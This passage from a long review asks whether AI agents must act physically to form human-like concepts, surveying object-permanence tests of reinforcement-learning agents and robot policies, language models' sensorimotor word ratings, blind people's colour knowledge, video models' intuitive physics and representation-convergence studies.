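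The compartments are much less informative about the trained agents. Dreamer 3 passed only 1% of the trials with the sphere in view and none with it hidden, so it would have failed the hidden version even with perfect object permanence. The children's score of 47% with the sphere in view is also hard to interpret, because it comes from a single tutorial task. It was not significantly lower than their score with the sphere hidden.

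In the chick task, Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 found the hidden sphere far more often than the random agents. This doesn't show that they expected the sphere to be behind a wall, because an agent can evidently find it quite often just by going around walls. The hand-coded agent, which has no memory, found it in 49% of trials, about twice as often as either Dreamer agent.

These agents learned from scratch and were not rewarded specifically for tracking hidden spheres, so their failure bears directly on the claim that interaction is enough to produce human-like concepts. Dreamer's result is especially relevant because Dreamer has a built-in world model and still didn't show reliable object permanence.

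These results don't rule out that acting can teach object permanence. The agents trained for 2 to 10 million steps, whereas Trrrrr trained for 70 million, according to the published version of *The Animal-AI Environment*. The children had at least four years of experience with real objects. Some agents also got worse as they learned more. Dreamer 1, which practised only basic skills, passed 80% of the basic tasks, but Dreamer 3 passed 18%, fewer than the random agents. Later practice may have overwritten what Dreamer 3 had learned earlier. The study trained only one agent with each combination of method and tasks, so some of the differences between agents could be luck.

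### Why passing and failing are both ambiguous

An agent can fail to find a hidden sphere because it steers badly, forgets where the sphere went or can't see small objects. It can also pass by using a shortcut. A total score doesn't separate these causes. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, try to separate them by using differences in what each task demands.

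The method begins with a formula for the chance that an agent passes a particular task. Leaving out an allowance for random noise, the formula is roughly

chance of passing = object permanence × navigation × vision

Each term is a number between 0 and 1. The terms multiply because good steering can't make up for being unable to see the sphere, or vice versa. The navigation term is itself a product of terms for ramps, platforms, red zones and open ground. If a task has no ramp, the ramp term is 1, so weakness on ramps doesn't lower the product. Otherwise, the ramp term equals the agent's ability with ramps.

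Memory affects the object-permanence term through the expression 1/(1 + e^−(m − t)), where t is how many seconds the sphere has been out of sight and m is the agent's memory ability in seconds. For an agent with m = 2, the expression equals 0.73 after one second and 0.12 after four. The term also falls as the number of possible hiding places rises.

The formula separates the causes of failure. For example, two agents might each pass 30% of tasks with a ramp and a hidden sphere. When the sphere is visible but the ramp remains, the first passes 90% and the second still passes 30%. Hiding the sphere cuts the first agent's pass rate to a third of what it was, so its weakness is in object permanence or memory. The second agent does no worse when the sphere is hidden, so its weakness must be elsewhere, perhaps with ramps. Tasks without ramps would show whether that is the cause.

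A real test has hundreds of tasks with many combinations of features, so a computer does this comparison for all the abilities at once. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts by treating a wide range of ability levels as plausible, then gives more weight to those that make the observed passes and failures likely. This produces an estimate of each ability and of how uncertain that estimate is.

### Agents that only appear to have object permanence

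Burden and colleagues split into two teams to check the method against known answers. One team invented 30 agents with particular strengths and weaknesses and generated their results. The other team had only the results and used the method to work out what each agent was like. This second team described about 75% of the agents correctly.

Two of the agents had similar total scores, passing 50% and 53% of the tasks. The method identified the first as succeeding at random. It rated the second near the top of the scale for object permanence but only 0.08 out of 1 for avoiding red zones. Their total scores alone would have made them look equally poor at finding hidden objects.

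The method did less well with two agents that the first team called "fraudsters". Both went to where they had last seen the sphere. They passed 99% and 94% of the tasks, and the second team credited them with object permanence. This strategy works in the tasks with compartments and holes, and fails only in the chick task, where it takes the agent into a red zone. The battery had only 36 chick tasks with a hidden sphere and 550 of the other two kinds, so these failures hardly affected the estimates.

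Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. That would probably catch these two agents, but only because someone had already thought of their shortcut and designed a task that defeats it. The method can compare only the explanations its users include. The second team left the type of task out of its formula, so it misjudged an agent that had object permanence in the compartment tasks but not in the others. The team also partly confused poor memory with poor object permanence, because the formula made one depend on the other.

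The method is therefore better at explaining failures than at confirming successes. It can show that a clumsy agent may still expect hidden objects to exist. To show that a successful agent expects this, researchers need enough tasks in which the obvious shortcuts lead to the wrong place.

People also look where they last saw something, which usually works. Someone who left a cup behind a cereal box will look there first. But if they had seen a friend reach behind the box and then walk to the sink, they would try the sink. An agent that only remembers places can't switch to the sink in this way, because it has no expectation about the cup itself.

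### What robot policies could do in October 2026

PPO and Dreamer-v3 were leading methods when those comparisons took place, but most capable robots now learn mainly from demonstrations. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested five recent policies on eight tasks inspired by research on infants and on affordances. None had been trained on the tasks.

Three of the policies, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, are earlier vision-language-action models in the same series as π0.7. MolmoAct2 is a vision-language-action model that also reasons about depth. DreamZero is a "world action model", which predicts video of the scene along with the robot's movements. All five had their final training on DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations.

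Each policy controlled a simulated arm in 1,009 ordinary indoor scenes with varied objects and camera positions. The researchers kept only scenes in which a planning program with full information could complete the task, so every scene was solvable. The study included no people, so it gives no human score and instead compares the robots with what psychologists know about human development.

| Task | What the robot must do | Success rates of the five policies |
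|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Lift an object with clutter around it | 2.8–18.0% |
| Covering | Lift an object with other things on top | 2.8–14.0% |
| Containment | Open a drawer and lift the object inside | 0% |
| Packing (two tasks) | Put the target and the clutter in a box | 2.2–14.2% |
| Grasping affordance | Lift an object by the right part, such as a hot pan by its handle | 9.4–26.6% |
| Stacking affordance | Stack two to four blocks, largest at the bottom | 0.1–0.2% |
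| Object permanence | Lift the mug that hides a ball | 0–0.3% |

These scores come from a simulator, but there is some evidence that they carry over to real robots. In cluttered scenes, the five policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in 295 real attempts, and their simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.79.

The robots succeeded less than half as often when five or more objects were close to the target as when it stood alone. In a sample of 200 scenes, almost all the extra failures in clutter came from robots reaching for the wrong object, which suggests they had trouble finding the target rather than controlling the arm.

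The grasping task has a useful control, similar to the transparent walls in Animal-AI. When Guru and colleagues counted any successful lift, whichever part the robot held, success rates roughly doubled. The robots could often pick the object up, but in about half of the successful lifts they held the wrong part. Changing the instruction from "pick up the pan" to "pick up the pan by the handle" made little difference.

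People hold a hot pan by its handle because the rest of it would burn them. Heat doesn't hurt a steel gripper, so nothing in a robot's own experience would teach it that reason for using the handle. Robots that fail to use the handle lack a distinction people make between parts of a pan, which isn't quite the same as misunderstanding how pans behave.

The near-zero scores for drawers and stacking are harder to interpret because both tasks require several accurate movements in a row. A robot could get any of those movements wrong without having a mistaken belief about containers or support. Guru and colleagues left the drawer task out of their detailed analysis because the result was uninformative and the task may have been too different from anything in the robots' training.

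### The ball under the mug

In the object-permanence task, two upside-down mugs hang above a surface with a ball below one of them. The mugs fall, and one covers the ball. The robot receives images throughout but must do nothing for the first five seconds. It then has to pick up the mug covering the ball.

None of the five policies has any memory of earlier images, so none could know which mug to choose. But a robot that always lifted one of the two mugs would be right half the time by chance, so a success rate of 0.3% or less suggests that the policies were also poor at grasping and rarely lifted a mug at all.

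To find out what memory would add, the researchers paired Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for reasoning about scenes, with a separate grasping policy. The Gemini model pointed to the mug it predicted was hiding the ball, and the policy did the grasping. This system succeeded in 28.2% of trials, compared with 17.3% when the same policy reached for a mug at random.

We can estimate from these two figures how often the system chose correctly. A random choice is right half the time, so the grasp must have worked in about 35% of attempts. If it worked equally well on either mug, a system that always chose correctly would have scored about 35%. The score of 28.2% therefore implies that Gemini pointed to the right mug around 81% of the time, and that the system's low overall score was mostly due to failed grasps.

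Even that 81% isn't good evidence of object permanence, because the ball stays where it is after the mug covers it. The system could succeed by pointing to where the ball last appeared, as the fraudulent agents of 2023 did. A better result would also have been poor evidence about learning by acting, because Gemini was trained on human data.

### What the robots' failures have in common

The policies tended to succeed and fail in the same scenes. In 38 of the occlusion task's 1,000 scenes, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero all succeeded. If their successes had been independent, there would have been about five such scenes. Some scenes are easier than others, but Guru and colleagues suspect that the shared training data also contributes to the overlap. About one in six of the DROID demonstrations they sampled had four or more objects close to the target, and instructions almost never mentioned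 a hidden object.

The robots may have failed partly because their demonstrators mostly picked up things in plain view. If so, the results are weak evidence about whether a robot that practised searching for hidden cups would come to expect a cup to still exist when hidden.

IMBench for intuitive manipulation, RoboWits for creative problem solving and RoboMME for memory are among the other 2026 robot tests that measure some of the same abilities. Guru and colleagues note that IMBench and RoboWits are confined to tabletops. In *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that existing tests can detect separate abilities, such as dividing an image into objects or recognising what an object can be used for, but not whether a system uses them together. When researchers supply the output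 of one ability as the input to another, as with the Sokoban agent's ready-made list of boxes, they do part of the task for the agent.

The mug task requires a robot to combine seeing the ball, remembering it and lifting the mug. But it tests only the fourth of Piaget's stages of object permanence, in which a child can find an object after watching someone hide it. Guru and colleagues plan to add the harder stages, in which the object moves while it is out of sight. For example, if someone slid the mug across the table with the ball under it, a robot that searched where it had last seen the ball would not find it.

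## Can a system learn the same concepts without acting?

The two-step argument gives physical interaction a special role, but interaction loses that role if machines can learn the same concepts equally well from text or video. This is true even if a particular robot learns its concept of a cup by handling cups. The agents that learned by acting were also poor at finding hidden objects, so the question is whether learners that only read or watch do any worse.

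These learners lack different things. A language model trained only on text has neither senses nor a body, while a video model receives images but never moves. People born blind move about and touch things all their lives, so their knowledge of colour is evidence of how much someone can learn without sight, but weak evidence of how much someone can learn without acting.

### How language models rate words

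*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,442 English words with people's. The human ratings came from two existing collections. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, size and how easy the thing is to picture. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience each thing through six senses, including interoception (sensation from inside the body), and through actions with five parts of the body. "Cup", for example, would probably score high for the hand and low for the foot.

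The researchers tested two models trained on text, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and two trained on text and images, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0. The models got almost the same instructions as people, but questions about their own sensory experience produced replies that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead. The test therefore measures how well a model can report people's experience. A model could do this well without grouping objects by touch or grip in any other task.

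Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Kind of rating | Dimensions | Comparisons (four models) | Model agreed with people about as well as people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sensory nor motor | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 6 | 24 | 4 |
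| Motor | 5 | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and motor successes. Its ratings correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings for pleasantness, but at only 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. The counts probably don't exaggerate the gap, because a real shortfall is easier to miss with fewer pairs of people to compare. The researchers had 105 pairs for each sensory dimension and 196 for each motor one, against 22,730 for each of the others.

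Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why motor ratings are the weakest. People may seldom write about the movements they make, or motor concepts may depend more on having a body. Only the second reason would make action necessary. If the first is right, a model might need only better text.

### Adding images, and adding human ratings

The models trained on images did better than the text-only models from the same companies. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports correlations with people's visual ratings of 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. For ratings of how easy a thing is to picture, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.91. In the 2025 version, the models improved most on the dimensions where people's ratings were most closely related to their visual ratings. This relationship accounted for 70% of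 the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 26% between PaLM 2 and Gemini. Touch was among the dimensions that improved, so images may help a model learn about more than how things look.

However, GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images, and its developer has not published most of them. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, and it performed about as well as GPT-4. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) reports that models trained on images, including GPT-4o, did no better than others on the visual ratings. The evidence that images help is therefore mixed, and a strong enough text model may not need them for this task.

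Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, found that a little human data made GPT-4o-mini's sensorimotor representations much more like people's. Although the model accepts images, its visual ratings initially had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. They trained it further on people's sensory and motor ratings, without a robot or camera, and tested it on other words. In a representational similarity analysis across all 11 dimensions, its correlation with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

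Some of this improvement generalized beyond the training examples. A version trained only on sensory ratings of Dutch words also improved on motor ratings of English words, from 0.11 to 0.35. But when the human data took the form of questions and answers instead of a rating task, the motor score reached only 0.14. Part of what the model learned may therefore be how people use the rating scale.

Even so, the result supports the view that text contains too little about movement more than the view that a learner must move. The ratings and all the text the model had read before came from people with bodies, so a language model that knows cups are for gripping learned this from people who have gripped them. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the work by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language.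 If language carries a great deal of it, the boundary between linguistic and bodily knowledge becomes less clear.

Ratings are also an easy test, because the question names the quality to consider. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list whatever properties an abstract word brings to mind. The best of 21 newer models had a correlation of 0.37 with people in the kinds of property it listed, while groups of people had correlations above 0.9 with each other. The models did better when asked for ratings. The researchers also found features that relate to the senses, internal states and social life inside the Gemma models. The models seem to have this information, but they use it less than people do unless a question calls for it.

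*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) argues that the weak sensory representations found by Xu and colleagues do not rule out better ones from the same models. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* reports that careful prompting can extract quite precise sensory judgements from language models. It also reports that GPT-4 divided up the same colours differently when asked in Russian than when asked in English.

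### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke is often credited with the view that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow, as an arbitrary fact, but would never really understand colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues tested this view in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). According to the National Eye Institute (2021), they found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why.

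Blind people can also work out what things look like when nobody has described them. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults estimated how many colours various objects would have. Both groups estimated more colours for objects whose colour serves a purpose, such as a book of fairy tales, than for objects such as an instruction manual. They explained their answers by what the maker would have intended. They could not have reached these answers just by memorising which colour goes with which object.

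*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that many blind people also know some of the structure of colour, such as that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They even share some associations that seem to come from seeing. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from an early age judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do. Language is a likely source of such associations. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) showed that the statistics of text contain similar ones, such as red with hot and blue with cold.

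Blind and sighted people's concepts do not match completely. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. People seem to learn large differences in size from conversation more easily than small ones.

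*Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* cites brain studies suggesting that blind and sighted people both have a system of colour knowledge derived from language, and that sighted people also have one derived from the senses. A blind person and a sighted person can therefore agree that bananas are yellow even though only the sighted person has the second system. A robot and a person could differ in the same way, and a test of what they say about cups would not detect the difference.

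Blind people also know from touch what surfaces, edges and solid objects are, and they can attach what they hear about colour to those objects. A language model has no such objects to start from, so blind people's success in learning about colour is weaker support for text-only learning than it first appears.

### Physics learned from video

A video model learns how things look and move without needing someone to describe them. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained a system called PLATO on simulated videos of simple objects, then tested it much as psychologists test infants. The tests covered five concepts: objects follow continuous paths, continue to exist when hidden, do not pass through each other, keep their features, and do not change direction without a cause. PLATO's prediction errors were larger for impossible events than for matched possible ones. But its designers had given it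 images already divided into objects, and comparable models without that division did worse.

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learned only from ordinary video and had no built-in list of objects. Garrido and colleagues reported in 2025 that its prediction errors could still be used to distinguish possible from impossible clips. This is evidence against the view that a learner has to handle objects to expect them to persist.

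*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) examines V-JEPA 2 and another video model, VideoMAE-v2. The researchers used pairs of clips from the IntPhys collection, in which an object might vanish, change shape or reverse its path. The clips in each pair differ at only one moment, so a model cannot separate them by colour or texture. The researchers trained linear probes on each layer to identify which clip was possible. In V-JEPA 2's early layers, the probes did little better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, their accuracy rose sharply to between 85% and 95%, then fell again towards the output. The poor early scores indicate that the answer could not simply be read from the input.

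The same researchers generated videos of a single moving ball, whose speed and direction they knew exactly. Probes could read speed from the earliest layers, but direction only from the layers where impossible events also became detectable. The model may not use an object's direction to detect that its path is impossible, though, because the patterns for the two were nearly orthogonal, so changing one would hardly affect the other. Direction was also spread over dozens of dimensions, and the researchers had to alter many of them together to control it.

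V-JEPA 2 seems to have separate, overlapping solutions to separate tasks. Joseph and colleagues conclude that it does not work like a physics engine, a program that stores a few quantities such as velocity and reuses them for every problem. This may not distinguish it from people, because psychologists disagree about whether people have something like a physics engine or rely on rules of thumb. But if people do have one, V-JEPA 2 can pass the same test as a person even though its internal organisation is quite different.

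Video models have done less well on newer tests. Joseph and colleagues note that they remain brittle on IntPhys 2, the successor to IntPhys. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) also shows that results can depend heavily on the probe. On a test called MVP, which uses closely matched videos, linear probes of the V-JEPA models scored between 43% and 48%. A small neural network used as a probe scored between 72% and 88%, and a probe that could compare moments in time scored above 93%. The stronger probes may be finding information that the models encode in a complicated form, or they may be computing some of the physics themselves. They helped less on IntPhys 2, and not in every case.

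The Dreamer agents had practised moving around objects in the Animal-AI arena but still rarely found a sphere that had dropped out of sight. V-JEPA learned from video without acting, yet its predictions reflected object permanence. The tests are too different to rank the systems directly, because V-JEPA only had to make a prediction, while the Dreamer agents had to steer to the right place. Still, the results suggest that the amount and variety of what a system sees may matter more for learning object permanence than whether it moves.

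### Kittens and other matched learners

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the best-known experiment on action itself. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from daily sessions in a carousel with patterned walls. One kitten walked, and the apparatus carried the other in a basket along a matching path so that both would see much the same things. Only the walking kitten could change what it saw by taking steps. Later, the kittens that had walked put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface, and avoided an apparent drop. The kittens that had ridden in the basket failed these tests, but soon recovered once they could run about freely.

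The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to move to learn to guide their movements by sight, but weaker evidence that they need to move to learn what objects are. A kitten that steps over an apparent edge may not see the drop, or may see it but not have learned how to move in response.

Researchers can match active and passive learners much more closely when both are machines. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney had one network learn to play Atari games by trial and error. A second network, with the same design and learning rule but different starting weights, learned from recordings of the first network's play, presented in the same order. The second network generally played much worse.

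If the two networks had started with the same weights, they would have stayed identical, because the learning rule uses only the recorded images, moves and rewards. Choosing a move therefore affects a machine's learning only through what it adds to the record, which is evidence about the learner's own mistakes. An active network that overrates a bad move will make that move and lose points, but the recordings a passive network learns from may contain no example of the move it overrates.

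The passive network had more to learn from than the passive kittens did, because it received a record of every move along with its result. The kittens rode with their feet off the floor and had no sense of having caused what they saw. A system that learns from video without motor commands is in the kittens' position. One that learns from recorded robot data, like V-JEPA 2-AC, is closer to the passive network.

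The Atari study measured how well the networks played, so it doesn't show whether their concepts differed. Clay and colleagues came closer to testing this in the Obstacle Tower. Their classifier encoded types of door about as well as the agent did, so human labels could apparently make up for not acting.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks with different data, designs and training tasks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises the reasoning by treating images, text and brain activity as projections of one underlying world. A photograph of a cup on a table and the sentence "there's a cup on the table" have a common cause, so representing that cause should help a network predict either kind of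 data. As evidence, Huh and colleagues found that the more capable a language model was, the more its organisation of captions resembled vision models' organisation of the matching pictures.

If the hypothesis is right, it supports the premise that different learners arrive at the same compact summaries. It also implies that action is only one of several sources of data. A robot's concepts might well resemble ours, but so might those of a good enough language model.

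The evidence looks weaker when corrected for network size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that making a network wider or deeper can by itself raise its similarity scores. To correct for this, they compared each score with scores obtained after shuffling the items. If two large networks score 0.40, but typically score 0.35 when the items are shuffled, most of the 0.40 has nothing to do with what the items are.

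After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Items still had the same near neighbours in different networks, but the distances between them differed. For example, two networks might both place a mug near a glass and a jar, but only one might place the glass much closer than the jar. Gröger and colleagues call the narrower claim, that networks converge on which items are near neighbours, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

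*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures that still showed the trend after the correction differ from the others both in what they compare and in whether they are local or global, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) repeated the correction on data prepared the way Huh and colleagues had prepared theirs. One global measure still trended in the same direction with language model size, so the paper treats global convergence as an open question.

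Another criticism is that the agreement is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that vision and language models agreed about broad classes almost as well as two models of the same kind did, but agreed less about the order of items within a class. Agreement about a fixed number of nearest neighbours fell as the collection of items grew. In a small collection with few mugs, a mug's nearest neighbour might be a glass, but in a very large one it will be another mug, and the models differ over which. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to a point. Among recent language models, those that reason better no longer match vision models more closely.

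### An agent that learned 108 instructions

Most of this work compares text with images. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) extends it to action, so the result is directly relevant to the two-step argument.

Their agent moved around a small grid world called BabyAI, which contained coloured balls, boxes and keys. It received an instruction, such as "go to the red ball", and an image of the squares near it. It could turn, move forward, pick things up, drop them and open doors. There were 108 instructions, one for every combination of six verb phrases, three objects and six colours. "Go to" and "move towards" required the same behaviour, as did "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid".

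The agent learned by imitation, although Milano and Nolfi describe its training as learning through interaction. A program that could already do every task produced 10,000 demonstrations, and the network learned to copy its moves. Unlike a language model, the agent had to connect words with images and movements. It had no earlier training on language, but part of its image network had learned from labelled photographs. Ten versions of the network, trained from different starting weights, succeeded in about 85% of the tasks that involved going to or picking up an object, and up to 95% of those that involved getting away from one.

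The network represented each instruction as a list of 128 numbers. For each instruction, the researchers found the others with the most similar lists and checked how many of these neighbours were also its neighbours in another model. They compared the agent with three language models (Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek), an older language model (BERT), and two models trained on pictures with captions (BLIP and CLIP).

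The agent shared 66% to 70% of its 15 nearest neighbours with BLIP and the three language models, compared with 13% for random vectors. (The abstract gives slightly higher figures.) Milano and Nolfi take this as a sign that language, vision and action lead to partly shared structures of meaning. But agreement on the single nearest neighbour was 4% to 7%.

Shared words could explain much of this pattern. Each verb phrase occurs in 18 of the instructions, so "pick up the red ball" has 17 others that begin the same way. Suppose two systems both place those 17 closest, but in independent random orders. On average, 15/17 (88%) of one system's 15 nearest neighbours would also be among the other's 15. The two systems would have the same single nearest neighbour only 1 time in 17 (6%).

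| Neighbours compared | Agent with BLIP and the three language models | Two systems that only group by verb phrase | Agent with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–7% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 24–25% | 29% | 4% |
| 10 | 46–47% | 59% | 8% |
| 15 | 66–70% | 88% | 13% |

The real figures rise with the number of neighbours in much the same way but are somewhat lower, as they would be if the grouping were slightly imperfect. Grouping by colour would give the same percentages, because each colour also occurs in 18 instructions. Either way, two systems could match each other this well by grouping sentences that share words, even if they did not agree at all on what the words refer to.

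Synonyms are a better test of shared meaning, and the result is poor. If two systems both placed a synonymous instruction nearest, they would agree on all 36 instructions that use "go to" or "move towards", each of which has one synonym. They would also agree by chance on about half of the 54 that use the three phrases for getting away, each of which has two synonyms. These matches alone would bring agreement on the single nearest neighbour to 58%. The actual agreement was at most 7%, so either the agent or the model it was compared with usually placed some other instruction closer than the synonym.

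Milano and Nolfi tested whether the match could be due to chance by shuffling which sentence went with which, and found this very unlikely. But shuffling also destroys any match in wording, so the test cannot rule out shared wording as the explanation. A simple control would be to represent each instruction only by the words it contains, without any training, and measure how well that matches the language models. Another would be to train an agent with the meanings of the phrases changed, so that "pick up" means "keep away". If the agent's match with the language models stayed the same, meaning could not be the cause.

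The other comparisons are also less impressive than the headline figure. The researchers rotated the agent's set of points to fit each model's as closely as possible. The remaining mismatch was about 0.75 to 0.80 for the three language models and above 0.85 for BLIP, compared with about 1 for random vectors. CLIP learned from pictures, as BLIP did, but it shared only 31% of the 15 nearest neighbours with the agent and matched its single nearest neighbour no more often than chance. Learning from pictures therefore doesn't reliably bring a model closer to the agent.

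The study included no human data, so it can't show that the agent's concepts resemble people's. Milano and Nolfi caution that similar organisation is not the same as understanding, and whether such similarity could amount to meaning is a further question. If their interpretation is right, it is evidence against the need for action, because models trained only on text would have arrived at the agent's structure without acting.

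### Which concepts seem to need action

Action seems least necessary for learning about qualities that people often discuss. A system can learn from text alone to give a good account of which things are pleasant, and people born blind can learn a great deal about colour from conversation. Video seems to be enough for a system to learn some expectations about objects, such as that they are solid and persist, at least when it is tested on predictions.

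The best candidates for concepts that need action are those tied to movement, such as how hard something is to lift or how to hold it. Someone must have acted for a system to learn these concepts, but that need not be the system itself. An observer can't tell how heavy four blocks that look alike are until something pushes them, but could learn this by watching another agent do it. Similarly, GPT-4o-mini learned a good deal from people's ratings about which words go with the hand.

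A robot can't learn what its own body can do from written descriptions, because nobody has written down how far its particular gripper can reach or how easily a wet mug slips out of it. It has to learn this from its own attempts or from recordings of a very similar body. This knowledge is also the least likely to match a person's, because human hands differ from the robot's gripper.

The evidence that language models lack motor concepts is old for this field. The four models in the main comparison by Xu and colleagues date from 2023, and GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024. *The Grounding Gap* tested 21 much newer models, but it used abstract words, which are a poor test of what a model knows about lifting and gripping. The weakness shrank a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it may have shrunk further since.

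None of these studies tested a robot on the same questions, so they cannot show that acting would close whatever gap remains. One could measure the distances between words for graspable things in π0.7 and in Gemma 3, the model it started from, and see which set is closer to the Lancaster ratings for the hand. One would also need to train a third copy of Gemma 3 on the same robot videos without the motor commands, to separate the effect of movement from that of extra images.

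## What could make an agent's concepts differ from ours?

A robot and a person could handle the same cups for years and still sort them differently, because they have different bodies, tasks and needs. They also start with different expectations, and the robot may have practised in a simulator whose physics is slightly wrong. These differences cast doubt on the premise that learners who interact with the same world form the same concepts.

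### Bodies and senses

People sort objects partly by what their own bodies can do with them. *Body size as a metric for the affordable world* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examined which actions people consider possible with objects of different sizes. The sizes varied continuously, but the objects fell into two groups, each with its own set of actions. The boundary depended on human body size and moved when people imagined being a different size. For a cat-sized robot, the boundary would presumably fall at a smaller object size.

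A robot's senses could also change how it groups things. A camera that measures only distance gives no information about colour, so it can't distinguish a cup of milk from a cup of coffee. Many depth cameras project infrared light, which passes through clear glass, so a drinking glass can show up as a gap. A robot with such a camera would have no reason to group the glass with the mugs until its gripper hit the glass. Infants learned about transparent walls in a similar way, when their hands couldn't get through.

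Two agents with different bodies can also use the same concept and get different answers. According to *Owning an Overweight or Underweight Body*, people judge very accurately whether they can fit through a gap, and they quickly adjust if their bodies become wider. They may be using a relation such as "the gap is wider than I am", in which their own width is a number they can update. A robot 70 centimetres wide and a person 45 centimetres wide could both use this relation to judge a 60-centimetre doorway, and each would correctly conclude that only the person fits. Updating a number works less well when bodies differ in kind, because no change of width would make a mug's handle useful to a suction gripper.

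Training a network on data from many different bodies may make its concepts depend less on any one body. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that robot policies gained most from data on human movements when their earlier training covered many tasks, scenes and robot bodies. As that training became more diverse, the network's internal activity for human and robot data became more alike. Because a single network learned from both kinds of data, this doesn't show that a robot and a person who learned separately would form similar concepts.

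In *DMAP* (2022), simulated agents learned to move in bodies whose proportions changed. Information about their current body helped them when the changes were large but made little difference when the changes were small. The experiment measured how well the agents moved, but not how they represented objects. To test the effect on concepts, researchers could train the same network from scratch in several bodies, with the same cups. They could then use representational similarity analysis to compare the resulting representations of the cups with each other and with people's judgements.

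How a robot represents its own body may also affect its concepts. In *Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, Hoffmann (2020) argues that robots rely on an explicit, accurate model of the body and lack the implicit sense of it that people get from combining touch, vision and other senses. He compares robots to Ian Waterman, who lost the sense of where his limbs were. Waterman lost it as an adult, after he had learned concepts such as "cup", so his case doesn't show what concepts someone would form without that sense from the start.

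### Tasks that reward only some distinctions

A learner can ignore any difference that never affects its success. If the cup robot earns a point for each cup on the shelf and loses none for spills, it has little reason to distinguish full cups from empty ones, except that full ones are harder to lift.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied networks trained to predict moves in Othello, whose top predictions were legal about 90% of the time. When they trained one network further to write out the whole board, it often made mistakes, but the mistaken board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to determine which moves were legal.

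The researchers also tested whether networks used the board when they learned something new. They assigned a 0 or a 1 at random to each arrangement of tiles, trained a network on a few examples, and checked its answers for other games. A network that relied on the full board should often give different answers for different boards. All five kinds of network were more likely to give two different boards the same answer if the same moves were legal on both. One of the five, a transformer (the design behind most language models), scored 0.62 out of 1 for telling boards apart, while an identical network that had never trained on Othello scored 0.84.

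More varied training could make more distinctions useful to an agent. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton and colleagues studied agents that played CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could choose how many different ones each agent trained on. Two researchers rated the features in each agent's network, judging whether they consistently responded to the same kind of object and affected the agent's estimate of success in a sensible way. The table gives the average ratings over two agents for each number of levels.

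| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so success in training did not show whether an agent had features people could recognise.

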